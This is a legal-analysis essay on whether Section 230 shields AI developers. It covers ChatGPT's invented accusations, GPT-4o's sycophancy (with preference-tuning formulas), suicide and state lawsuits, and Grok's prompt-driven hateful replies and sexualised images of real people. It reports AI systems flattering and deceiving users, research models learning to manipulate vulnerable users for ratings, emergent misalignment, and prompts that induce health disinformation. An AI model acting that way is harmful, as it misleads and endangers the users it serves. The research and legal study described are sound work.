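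She could also point to courts that had protected software which condenses or rearranges other people's text. The most helpful precedent is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, in which a Google search result ran together neighbouring entries from a list of Texas cases, so that Colin O'Kroley's name appeared beside a reference to indecency with a child. He had nothing to do with that offence, and no author had linked him to it. The Sixth Circuit still held that Section 230 protected Google. A developer can argue that a language model also creates false impressions from innocent text automatically, though on a larger scale, and that this does not make the developer the provider of those impressions either.

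Miers also argued on practical grounds that, without protection, a developer would have to foresee every prompt that might produce a libel, and people could bait a chatbot into defaming them and then sue. Small developers, unlike Google, could not afford to defend such cases.

In a comment below the article, an account named jmiers230 conceded that the argument from remixed text was not the strongest, and said the better one was that the user who writes the query is the original provider of the content. That argument is persuasive when the user requests the accusation. It is less persuasive for Riehl, who did ask for accusations, but only those in a real document. If he provided the embezzlement claim, he accused his own friend without knowing it. He would also have been the only person to receive the accusation, so there would have been no publication to anyone else and therefore no libel.

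Eugene Volokh, a law professor and free-speech scholar, took the opposite view in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* and the longer article it comes from. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, reports his answer to the point about remixing, which is that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have met before. That has never excused a person who arranges them into a libel. The reply is a good one, because a false accusation does its damage as a whole statement, not through its individual words. It also explains the limits of *O'Kroley*. The words in that search result appeared on a real page in the same order, and a reader who clicked on the link could see that they belonged to separate cases. The accusation against Walters had no comparable source. OpenAI's own expert listed "generating never-before-seen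 content in seconds" among the core benefits of a language model.

Volokh also objected that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone", in a passage quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. Section 230 normally leaves the injured person free to sue whoever wrote the post. Baughman, who represents Starbuck, made the same objection and called the result unprecedented. In practice, many people already have nobody to sue, because anonymous posters are hard to find and seldom have money. But the statute presupposes that another provider exists, so if there isn't one, that is a reason to doubt that the statute applies, as well as a reason to dislike the outcome.

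Calling the chatbot itself the other provider does not help either. The definition covers a "person or entity", and a claimant cannot sue software separately from the company that owns and runs it.

Miers has since changed her mind. She told Reason that chatbots are tightly controlled systems that reflect their developers' intentions, so the developers are at least partial creators and Section 230 does not protect them. She would still shield a developer from liability if it had taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them, and she favours a new immunity written for AI. Her new position is easier to apply to a model's general tone than to Walters's case, because nobody at OpenAI intended ChatGPT to call him an embezzler.

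Others support Volokh's conclusion, some with qualifications. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said that it would not protect content that ChatGPT creates, though courts give little weight to a legislator's later opinion when interpreting a statute. An article in the James Madison Institute's *The Journal, Fall 2025* accepted that language models can contribute materially to unlawful speech that nobody else wrote, but expected such cases to be narrow. Baughman wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI.

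### A training objective aimed at nobody

OpenAI trained its model to predict text and then to give answers that people preferred. Neither objective concerned Walters. A developer would argue that such general objectives cannot materially contribute to one false sentence, and *Dirty World* gives that argument some support by analogy. Scoring that rewards a confident guess encourages true answers as well as false ones, so it looks more like the Dirty World site's invitation to gossip than Accusearch's orders for private phone records.

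The analogy fails because the court in both of those cases had to decide how far a company was responsible for what someone else chose to supply. OpenAI's model generated the accusation against Walters, and nobody else supplied it. Judge Seeborg's approach in *Bouck*, which did not depend on foresight, fits a chatbot better.

A developer can still argue that "responsible" in the statute's definition means blameworthy, not merely being the cause. A company that trained its model with care might cause a false sentence without being to blame for it. No ruling on a chatbot has settled which meaning applies. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would establish only that the developer was not a provider, and the defence also requires that someone else was. For an invented accusation, the developer's best remaining option is to persuade the court that *O'Kroley* covers a sentence that did not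 come from any web page.

The technology law clinic at New York University suggested a different approach in a brief supporting neither side in *Walters*. As Law360 reported, the clinic urged the judge to ask whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the output. That is a sensible test for fault, since it spares developers from liability merely for knowing that models make mistakes. But it would be a poor test of who provided the words. Walters could not reproduce the error a day later, so he had little hope of tracing it to a design decision. Under this test, a developer whose model invented crimes at random would have a better Section 230 defence than one whose model made the same identifiable mistake every time.

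If Starbuck could prove his theory, it would remove the difficulty, because an objective designed to produce false accusations against conservatives is not general. Miers accepted even in 2023 that a developer would probably lose protection if it hard-coded unlawful answers. Documents proving his theory would also be strong evidence of actual malice. A milder bias would be harder to classify. If Google had tuned its model to be more critical of activists like Starbuck, without wanting it to say anything false, it might have raised the odds of a libel in the same indirect way as a scoring rule that rewards guesses.

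The letters to Google's lawyers may help him show malice, but they would help him less under Section 230. Courts have long protected services that left a user's post online after a complaint, because knowing that a statement is false does not make a company its author. The prompts could matter a great deal, because Google could name the user as another provider of any accusation the user had requested. Adams's opinion lists the 22 statements but not the prompts that produced them.

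## GPT-4o's flattery and training on human preferences

In spring 2025 OpenAI traced GPT-4o's excessive flattery to changes it had just made in tuning the model, whereas nobody traced ChatGPT's accusation against Mark Walters to a particular training decision. Flattery is lawful, but several families and state governments now blame it for deaths and other harm. Their lawsuits ask courts to hold a developer responsible for tendencies it trained into a model.

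### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, which researchers define as "single-mindedly" pursuing human approval, in a definition quoted by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. As well as praising users too much, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

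OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led the model to give answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail. OpenAI tunes a model towards answers that score well on several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The choice of signals and their weights shapes how the model behaves.

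The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

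Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its tests before release measured it. The tests it did run had good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released the model because of those results, despite its testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

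By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

These accounts are good evidence of how OpenAI decided to release the update, because a company has little reason to invent warnings that it overrode. They are weaker evidence of what caused the flattery. OpenAI called its findings an early assessment, wrote only that each change "may have played a part", and did not publish an experiment measuring the effect of removing the new signal. The accounts also leave some doubt about when OpenAI began to train on users' ratings. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of its training, while in the second it describes an extra signal introduced with this update. Both may be accurate if OpenAI had previously used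 the data in another way, but the dates could matter to anyone suing over an earlier version.

### How ratings change the odds of an answer

Preference tuning in its standard form begins with raters' choices between pairs of answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

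If A scores one point more than B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. Once the reward model predicts such choices well, it can score millions of answers that no person has read.

The developer next adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A model that pursued the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original. Training then tries to maximise

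average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ gives the probability of each answer before tuning and π gives it afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities has moved from the first, and β sets the price of moving. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which means that r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be equal for every answer y. Solving for π gives

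π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by exp(r/β). Dividing by Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and before training the model flatters the user 10% of the time and criticizes the plan frankly 90% of the time. Raters like the flattering answer slightly better, which gives it a reward advantage of 1, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the flattering answer's probability by exp(2), or about 7.4, which gives 0.74 before rescaling, while the frank answer stays at 0.90. After rescaling, the model flatters the user 0.74/1.64, or about 45%, of the time. This happens even though nobody told the model to flatter anyone and raters preferred the frank answer in more than a quarter of comparisons.

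The same formula shows how a new signal can undo an old one. Suppose flattery scores one point below frankness on the primary signal and one point above it in users' ratings, and the developer takes a weighted average of the two. With the same starting point and β, the results are as follows.

| Weight on users' ratings | Combined advantage of flattery | Chance of a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
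| 0% | −1 | 1.5% |
| 25% | −0.5 | 4% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 23% |
| 100% | 1 | 45% |

These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals, and real training approaches the optimum without reaching it. But they are consistent with OpenAI's explanation that a signal useful by itself could weaken another that had restrained flattery. They also show two separate contributions, since users supply the ratings and the developer chooses β and the weights.

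### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

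They attribute the conversations to deliberate design, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Their most specific allegations concern the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. In May 2024, they allege, OpenAI replaced a rule that required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with an instruction to give users space to feel heard, and added that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section that asked for extra care. These allegations concern tuning as well as policy, because OpenAI's reward signals partly measure agreement with the Model Spec.

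The update of 25 April cannot have contributed to Adam's death, which happened two weeks earlier, so his parents need evidence about the versions he used. They also overstate the scope of the 2022 guidelines, which covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not every discussion of suicide. The 2024 text also told the model to encourage people to seek support and to provide crisis resources, and the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI can therefore argue that the conversations violated its instructions. His parents can reply that instructions to stay supportive and never leave were bound to conflict with the rest.

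Their evidence about testing is stronger. They cite figures that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5, which show that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in tests with several exchanges. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The family also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but that nothing ended the conversations.

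OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's argument that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. The Verge reported that, in the same *Raine* filing, OpenAI also invoked Section 230 and relied on its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI had not raised Section 230 in its winning motion in *Walters*.

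No court is known to have ruled on that defence. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with 11 other cases, over the Raines' objection. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) also halted challenges to the pleadings until a new judge took charge. More suits have followed, and some use OpenAI's explanation of the April episode against the company. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive as evidence that design choices led to a near-fatal crisis.

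### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" that is particularly dangerous for adolescents, and describes how human trainers helped shape ChatGPT's answers. It relies on Florida's consumer-protection statute and public nuisance law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* also lists claims for negligence and strict liability for defective design. Later that month, 42 states jointly subpoenaed OpenAI about sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

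Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. This argument resembles their earlier one about social media feeds, and the complaint about advertisements that Meta's software had optimised to attract clicks.

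OpenAI's own accounts support only part of the manipulation theory. They show that the company trained on users' approval and released a model that users liked, but not that it wanted people to become dependent, and it withdrew the update within days. Internal documents about engagement could supply the missing evidence, which may be why the subpoena covers them.

The deception claims avoid much of the argument over Section 230. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, OpenAI provided that statement, regardless of who provided the chatbot's replies. Sycophancy is then relevant as evidence that the statement was false. Section 230 is a stronger defence against claims that the replies themselves injured people.

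OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to what it calls "industry-leading age-specific protections". A federal judge had sent Florida's case back to state court the month before (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The nine suits were therefore at an early stage in early December, and no court had been reported as ruling on whether Section 230 applies to any of them.

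### Who supplies the approval

No court has applied either test to preference tuning, so the rest of this comparison is argument. OpenAI's case for neutrality is that approval is a general signal. The same buttons appear under a recipe, a poem and a conversation about depression. Users can approve of anything, and OpenAI does not know in advance what they will reward. The nearest precedent is *Kimzey*, in which Yelp kept its protection because users supplied the ratings and Yelp's software only averaged them.

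Yelp's average rating shows what earlier customers thought of a locksmith, whereas a chatbot tuned on ratings of old answers generates new answers for other people. If the chatbot encourages a suicidal stranger, a user who once gave a thumbs-up to praise for a poem did not provide that encouragement, even if the click slightly changed the model's weights.

Developers can also argue that tuning only makes some answers more frequent, because it multiplies probabilities the model already had and never adds an answer that was previously impossible. Meta's targeting in *Suddeth* similarly gave a scam a larger audience. But the scammers in *Suddeth* had written the advertisement, while usually nobody outside the company has written the chatbot's reply. "More frequent" can also greatly understate the change. With a reward advantage of 3 and a β of 0.2, an answer that originally had a one-in-a-million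 chance would reach about 77% at the optimum, although in practice a model might never produce such a rare answer during training and so would never be rewarded for it.

One argument against treating this training as neutral is that the developer chose approval as the target and hired and instructed the raters. Its instructions can be general or specific. Asking raters to prefer helpful answers resembles providing the open comment box in *Roommates.com*. At the other extreme, telling them to reward answers that supply a method of self-harm would be close to Accusearch's orders for confidential records. The alleged instruction never to leave a conversation about suicide falls in between, because it directly concerns suicide but does not ask the model to encourage it. The Raines therefore have a better argument for material contribution based on this instruction than on sycophancy in general.

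The source of the ratings might also matter. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) distinguishes feedback that a company commissions from feedback that users give without its direction. A company that hires contractors to write answers and refine a model's message looks more like a publisher creating its own material, which Section 230 does not usually protect. A company that uses ratings directly from users may be protected, because those ratings make the model depend more on third-party content. But Henderson and colleagues also noted that outsiders can manipulate such a model, as in 2016, when users drove Microsoft's Tay chatbot to produce large amounts of harmful speech.

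The distinction works better for sample answers than for ratings. A contractor who writes an answer supplies words that the model may repeat, whereas a rater usually supplies only a preference between two answers the model has already written. That preference is hard to call the "information provided by another" when the claim concerns a later reply. If clicking a button is too little to make a user a provider of that reply, the same click by a paid rater cannot add much to the developer's responsibility. The instructions the paid rater followed are better evidence of that responsibility than the click.

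The distinction could also encourage developers to rely on the wrong training signal, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. According to OpenAI, users' ratings pushed the model towards flattery, while the company's primary signal restrained that tendency. If only training on users' ratings preserved the defence, developers would have a legal reason to prefer the less reliable signal. The same distinction raises the related worry that developers could lose legal protection by tuning a model for safety.

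Paid raters do create a record of what the company wanted. Henderson and colleagues imagined a company that tells its employees to make a model always responsive to users, with no exception for criminal requests, so the employees train it to help with crimes. They thought such a case would be rare but unusually easy to prove, because the employees would be knowingly making the model better at a harmful task on the company's instructions. Their example concerned aiding and abetting, which probably requires more than general knowledge that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice.

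### What a developer could foresee

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the effects of its tuning matters mainly for negligence claims. It would matter under Section 230 only if a court interpreted "responsible" to mean blameworthy.

Researchers had published strong evidence about flattery before April 2025. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answers raters chose. They also tested a reward model on common misconceptions, and it scored an answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a plain correction 95% of the time. A fuller, more helpful correction usually scored above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher in about 45% of comparisons.

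An experiment from November 2024 came closer to what OpenAI did. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users instead of paid raters, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else normally. Further safety training helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Because the users were simulated and the models were small, the experiment does not show what would happen in ChatGPT. But it gave developers reason to think that a test of average satisfaction, like the one OpenAI relied on, could miss harm to a vulnerable minority.

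In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford tuned five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. The same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the sycophantic model more. Training a model on such ratings would reward the behaviour that the researchers considered harmful.

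Other side effects were much harder to predict. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow bad habit had led to bad behaviour outside coding. The effect disappeared when they used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class.

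Experts surveyed before publication failed to predict the result, which is unusually direct evidence that it was hard to foresee. It would have been hard to blame a developer for missing the effect in 2024, but that excuse was much weaker by the middle of 2025. By then, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had used bad medical advice to produce the effect in up to 40% of answers, and had produced it in models with as few as half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI had found an internal pattern that helped to detect the effect, and had shown that training on about 120 good examples could reverse it.

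The emergent misalignment experiments show why a developer cannot assume that a narrow change has narrow effects, and why it should test for more than the behaviour it meant to change. They don't show that emergent misalignment caused GPT-4o's flattery, because the researchers trained on deliberately bad examples, while OpenAI rewarded answers that people liked.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss another suit, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, because it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is stronger against a claim that OpenAI had a duty to warn about one man than against a claim that it tuned its model carelessly. Negligence generally requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the particular conversation. By April 2025, it was foreseeable that rewarding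 agreement could lead a model to encourage someone in a crisis. Whether this was foreseeable when OpenAI tuned the versions that Adam Raine used depends on what OpenAI knew and which signals it was using at the time.

### Suing over the design

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how a claimant may avoid the two tests. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, claiming, among other things, that the app was a defective product. The defendants argued for dismissal based on the First Amendment and ordinary product law, but did not argue that Section 230 protected them.

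In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The alleged defects included not checking users' ages and not letting users exclude indecent content. She was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

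Who provided the content can be irrelevant to a design claim, because the duty is to build a reasonably safe product. The Ninth Circuit accepted such a claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), about a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Parents of boys who died in a crash sued over the feature, not over anything another user had posted. The monitoring test in *California v. Meta* supports the same conclusion, because a chatbot developer could change its reward signals or test longer conversations without monitoring anyone's posts.

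Similar claims have succeeded at early stages against companies that do display other people's posts. In November 2025, a California judge refused to end cases about social media and young people's mental health on Section 230 grounds, and sent three to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). Another tentatively rejected the defence for TikTok's allegedly addictive features (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). But the defence succeeded in *M.P. v. Meta*, because the claimant could not explain what was wrong with Facebook's algorithm without relying on the posts it favoured.

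Sycophancy is hard to fit into Conway's distinction between the app and its expressions. An app lacks an age check whatever its chatbot writes, but a tendency to flatter appears only in the chatbot's words. A developer could say that a complaint about excessive agreement is therefore about expression. The claimant could reply that the defect is the reward given to agreement, which affects answers on every subject, and that the harmful answers are only evidence of it. This argument is more convincing if the claimant can identify a safer reward signal or a test that would have revealed the problem. OpenAI's accounts help with both, since they describe a signal that had restrained sycophancy and a test that the company later added.

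Claimants are extending the approach to earlier stages of training. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a suit in which Kentucky alleges that Character.AI used models trained on "vast, uncurated internet data sets" without strict enough moderation. A design claim could therefore cover a choice of training data that would probably not meet the material-contribution test.

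Judge Seeborg, who decided *Bouck*, is now hearing *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a design case about ChatGPT. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg claims that the chatbot contributed to his suicide, and a separate state case concerns his killing of his mother. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg refused in April 2026 to pause the federal case until the state case ended. That ruling did not concern Section 230. If OpenAI raises Section 230 as a defence in the federal case, Seeborg will have to decide whether the estate is suing over ChatGPT's design or over its words. If it is suing over the words, he will also have to decide whether his reasoning in *Bouck* about Meta's advertisements applies to a chatbot's replies.

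## Grok's system prompts and missing refusals

Soelberg's estate will probably need internal records to show how OpenAI tuned ChatGPT. A system prompt is easier to examine because it is in ordinary language. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes prompts for its chatbot Grok. It trains Grok and runs it on the social network X, so it is both developer and deployer. (xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and has since changed its name, but most of the lawsuits use the old one.) In 2025, xAI twice blamed instructions in Grok's prompt for offensive replies. A few months later, Grok turned photographs of real people into sexual images because users asked for them and no safeguard stopped it.

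### What xAI changed in May and July 2025

X users can tag Grok in a post, and it replies publicly. On 14 May 2025, it began adding remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or publish the added words, but it began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised to stop employees from changing them without review.

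Some of Grok's replies that day stated that its creators had told it to treat the genocide as real. These replies are better evidence than the one about "engineered bias" that Starbuck got from Google's AI, because a model receives its system prompt as text and can repeat it, perhaps inaccurately.

In early July xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". Late on 7 July it released another update. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish-sounding surnames. On 12 July xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions that the update had brought back for 16 hours. Its engineers had removed lines one after another to see which mattered, and identified three. These told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct,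 to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

The line about substantiated claims was not among the three, so the published prompt did not show all the instructions Grok was following. xAI also described the fault as independent of the underlying language model. That is true in that nobody had retrained the model, but an instruction affects the output only through the model's weights, and another model might have followed the same three lines without praising Hitler.

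Removing a line and running the model again is a much cheaper experiment than retraining a model without one document. If p₁ is the rate of hateful replies with the line and p₀ the rate without it, the share of those replies that the line accounts for is

1 − p₀/p₁

If Grok gave 120 hateful replies in 1,000 with the line in its system prompt and 2 in 1,000 without it, the line would account for about 98% of the hateful replies given with it. These figures are hypothetical because xAI did not publish its results. A claimant could request the real figures in discovery, or repeat the test if xAI had kept that version of the model.

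### When an instruction is a contribution

No court has decided whether a system prompt makes a company an information content provider, but a system prompt is arguably the easiest design choice to treat as a contribution. The company writes the instruction, the wording shows what output it was meant to elicit, and users cannot remove it, just as subscribers could not skip the questions on Roommates.com. Suppose a prompt tells a chatbot that whenever anyone asks about a certain mayor, it should say she took bribes. If that is false, the company itself has supplied the libel and would lose under both tests.

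The May instruction, as xAI described it, was nearly as specific. But most of what Grok posted in the two incidents was offensive but lawful in the United States, so xAI had little need for Section 230's protection.

xAI might still say that an employee who broke its rules was the real provider. An employer usually answers for what its staff do as part of their jobs, and a court could find that a rogue edit falls outside that. The argument would be difficult to sustain even so, because xAI's own software went on applying the edit to every reply, and the employee did not write the replies.

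The case for contribution is weaker when the instruction is vague. "Do not be afraid to offend" invites rudeness, most of which is lawful, just as Dirty World's invitation to submit "dirt" could attract true gossip. The instruction to reflect the tone of a post is harder to classify. xAI said this instruction led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. If Grok only repeated a claim, another user had supplied it, but any accusation Grok added while matching the tone came from Grok alone.

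The fact that nobody at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler could help defeat a claim that requires fault, but it would not satisfy Section 230's requirement that the content come from another provider.

### Prompts written for another company's model

Many businesses write system prompts for models they did not train. Natansh Modi and colleagues tested how far such a prompt can change a model's answers, and published their study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in June 2025. They used the interfaces that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI offer to businesses, along with an openly available Meta model. They instructed each model to answer health questions falsely, in a scientific tone and with convincing references, then asked it ten questions, twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, while Claude 3.5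 Sonnet did so 8 times out of 20.

The sample is small, the models are now old and the instructions were malicious, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of a prompt as vague as xAI's in July. But it separates the influence of the prompt from that of training, which usually operate together. Models that normally give sound advice about vaccines stopped doing so because of the prompt, and one model refused more often than the other four because of its training.

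If a deployer used such a prompt on the public, it would clearly be a provider of the false answers. The model's developer could then point to another provider, which OpenAI could not do in *Walters*. That might not protect the developer, because the definition covers anyone responsible "in part" and the developer's model composed the false references. The developer's case would be strongest if the deployer had dictated the false claim and the model had only repeated it.

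The positions reverse when the prompt is harmless. Suppose a bank instructs a chatbot to be friendly and brief, and the model invents a fraud conviction for one of the bank's customers. The bank could argue that the developer provided the accusation and the bank's website only displayed it. A deployer might then have a Section 230 defence that the developer lacks, if the developer counts as "another information content provider". A contract between the two companies can settle who pays, but it can't settle who provided the words. xAI cannot use this argument on X, where it is both developer and deployer.

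### Sexual images of real people

In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool that generates and edits images and video, with a "spicy" mode for sexual content. In December xAI opened image editing on X to all users. A user could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask it to show the person undressed or in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 23 January for a South Carolina woman and others like her, cites two estimates of how many of Grok's images were sexualised. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and the New York Times judged that at least 41% were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share that sexualised men, women or children at 65%. Neither estimate measures how many images were unlawful. *Defective by Design* (Baldocchi,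 2026) cites an analysis that found the trend began with adult performers making images of themselves.

The woman had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. X took three days to remove it. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that her complaint makes eleven claims, including defective design, negligence, invasion of privacy and defamation. The table lists the design choices behind these claims. Its last column is argument, since no court has applied the material-contribution test to any of those choices.

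| Design choice | What the plaintiffs allege | Strength as a material contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | xAI did not filter out sexual images as its competitors do | Weak: xAI left in material that others made |
| Testing | xAI did not have experts try to defeat its safeguards properly before release | Weak: this is mainly evidence of carelessness |
| Prompt filter | xAI did not block abusive requests | Weak alone: the request came from the user |
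| System prompt | A published prompt allowed adult sexual content without restriction | Moderate: xAI wrote it, but it covers lawful content too |
| "Spicy" mode | It produced nudity even when users had not asked for it | Strong: no user supplied that element |
| Image check | xAI did not screen finished images effectively | Depends on whether the image counts as the user's |
| Automatic posting | Grok published the result on X | Weak alone: this spreads an image but does not make it unlawful |

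The plaintiffs rely heavily on the system prompt, under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless other instructions specified otherwise. They say this "expressly programmed" Grok to make whatever sexual content a user requested. That overstates the wording, which gives a permission and is less specific than an order. Most adult sexual content is also lawful, and the plaintiffs acknowledge that a separate prompt prohibited child sexual abuse material. The file they cite is named for Grok 4.1 Thinking, a language model, and they do not establish that it controlled image editing on X.

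The allegation about "spicy" mode is stronger. In August 2025, a reporter asked for images of Taylor Swift, without requesting nudity, and received topless videos. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a January post in which Musk wrote that Grok was supposed to allow partial nudity only for "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". If that was the policy, the videos were a malfunction, and xAI could use that to deny intent, but it could not attribute the nudity to the reporter.

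Three Tennessee teenagers filed another class action in March, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, saw it as a possible test of Section 230. By July the suit had five plaintiffs. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the plaintiff in a later proposed class action makes a more serious claim about training, alleging that xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into it. If she can prove this, xAI used its own model's images to make similar ones more likely, which goes further than leaving bad material in a large collection.

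Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, had sued in New York on 15 January. According to Baldocchi, she argues that Grok is a defective product for which xAI is strictly liable. She alleges that Grok replied that it would stop making sexualised images of her and then made many more. A chatbot's reply does not change its weights or switch on a filter, so the exchange is poor evidence that xAI agreed to anything. Her request that Grok stop could still help show that xAI had notice, if a person or a monitoring system at the company saw it.

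### The disputes over where to sue

Most of the rulings so far concern procedure. X's terms send disputes to federal court in northern Texas, and xAI has tried to enforce them against people who say Grok abused their images.

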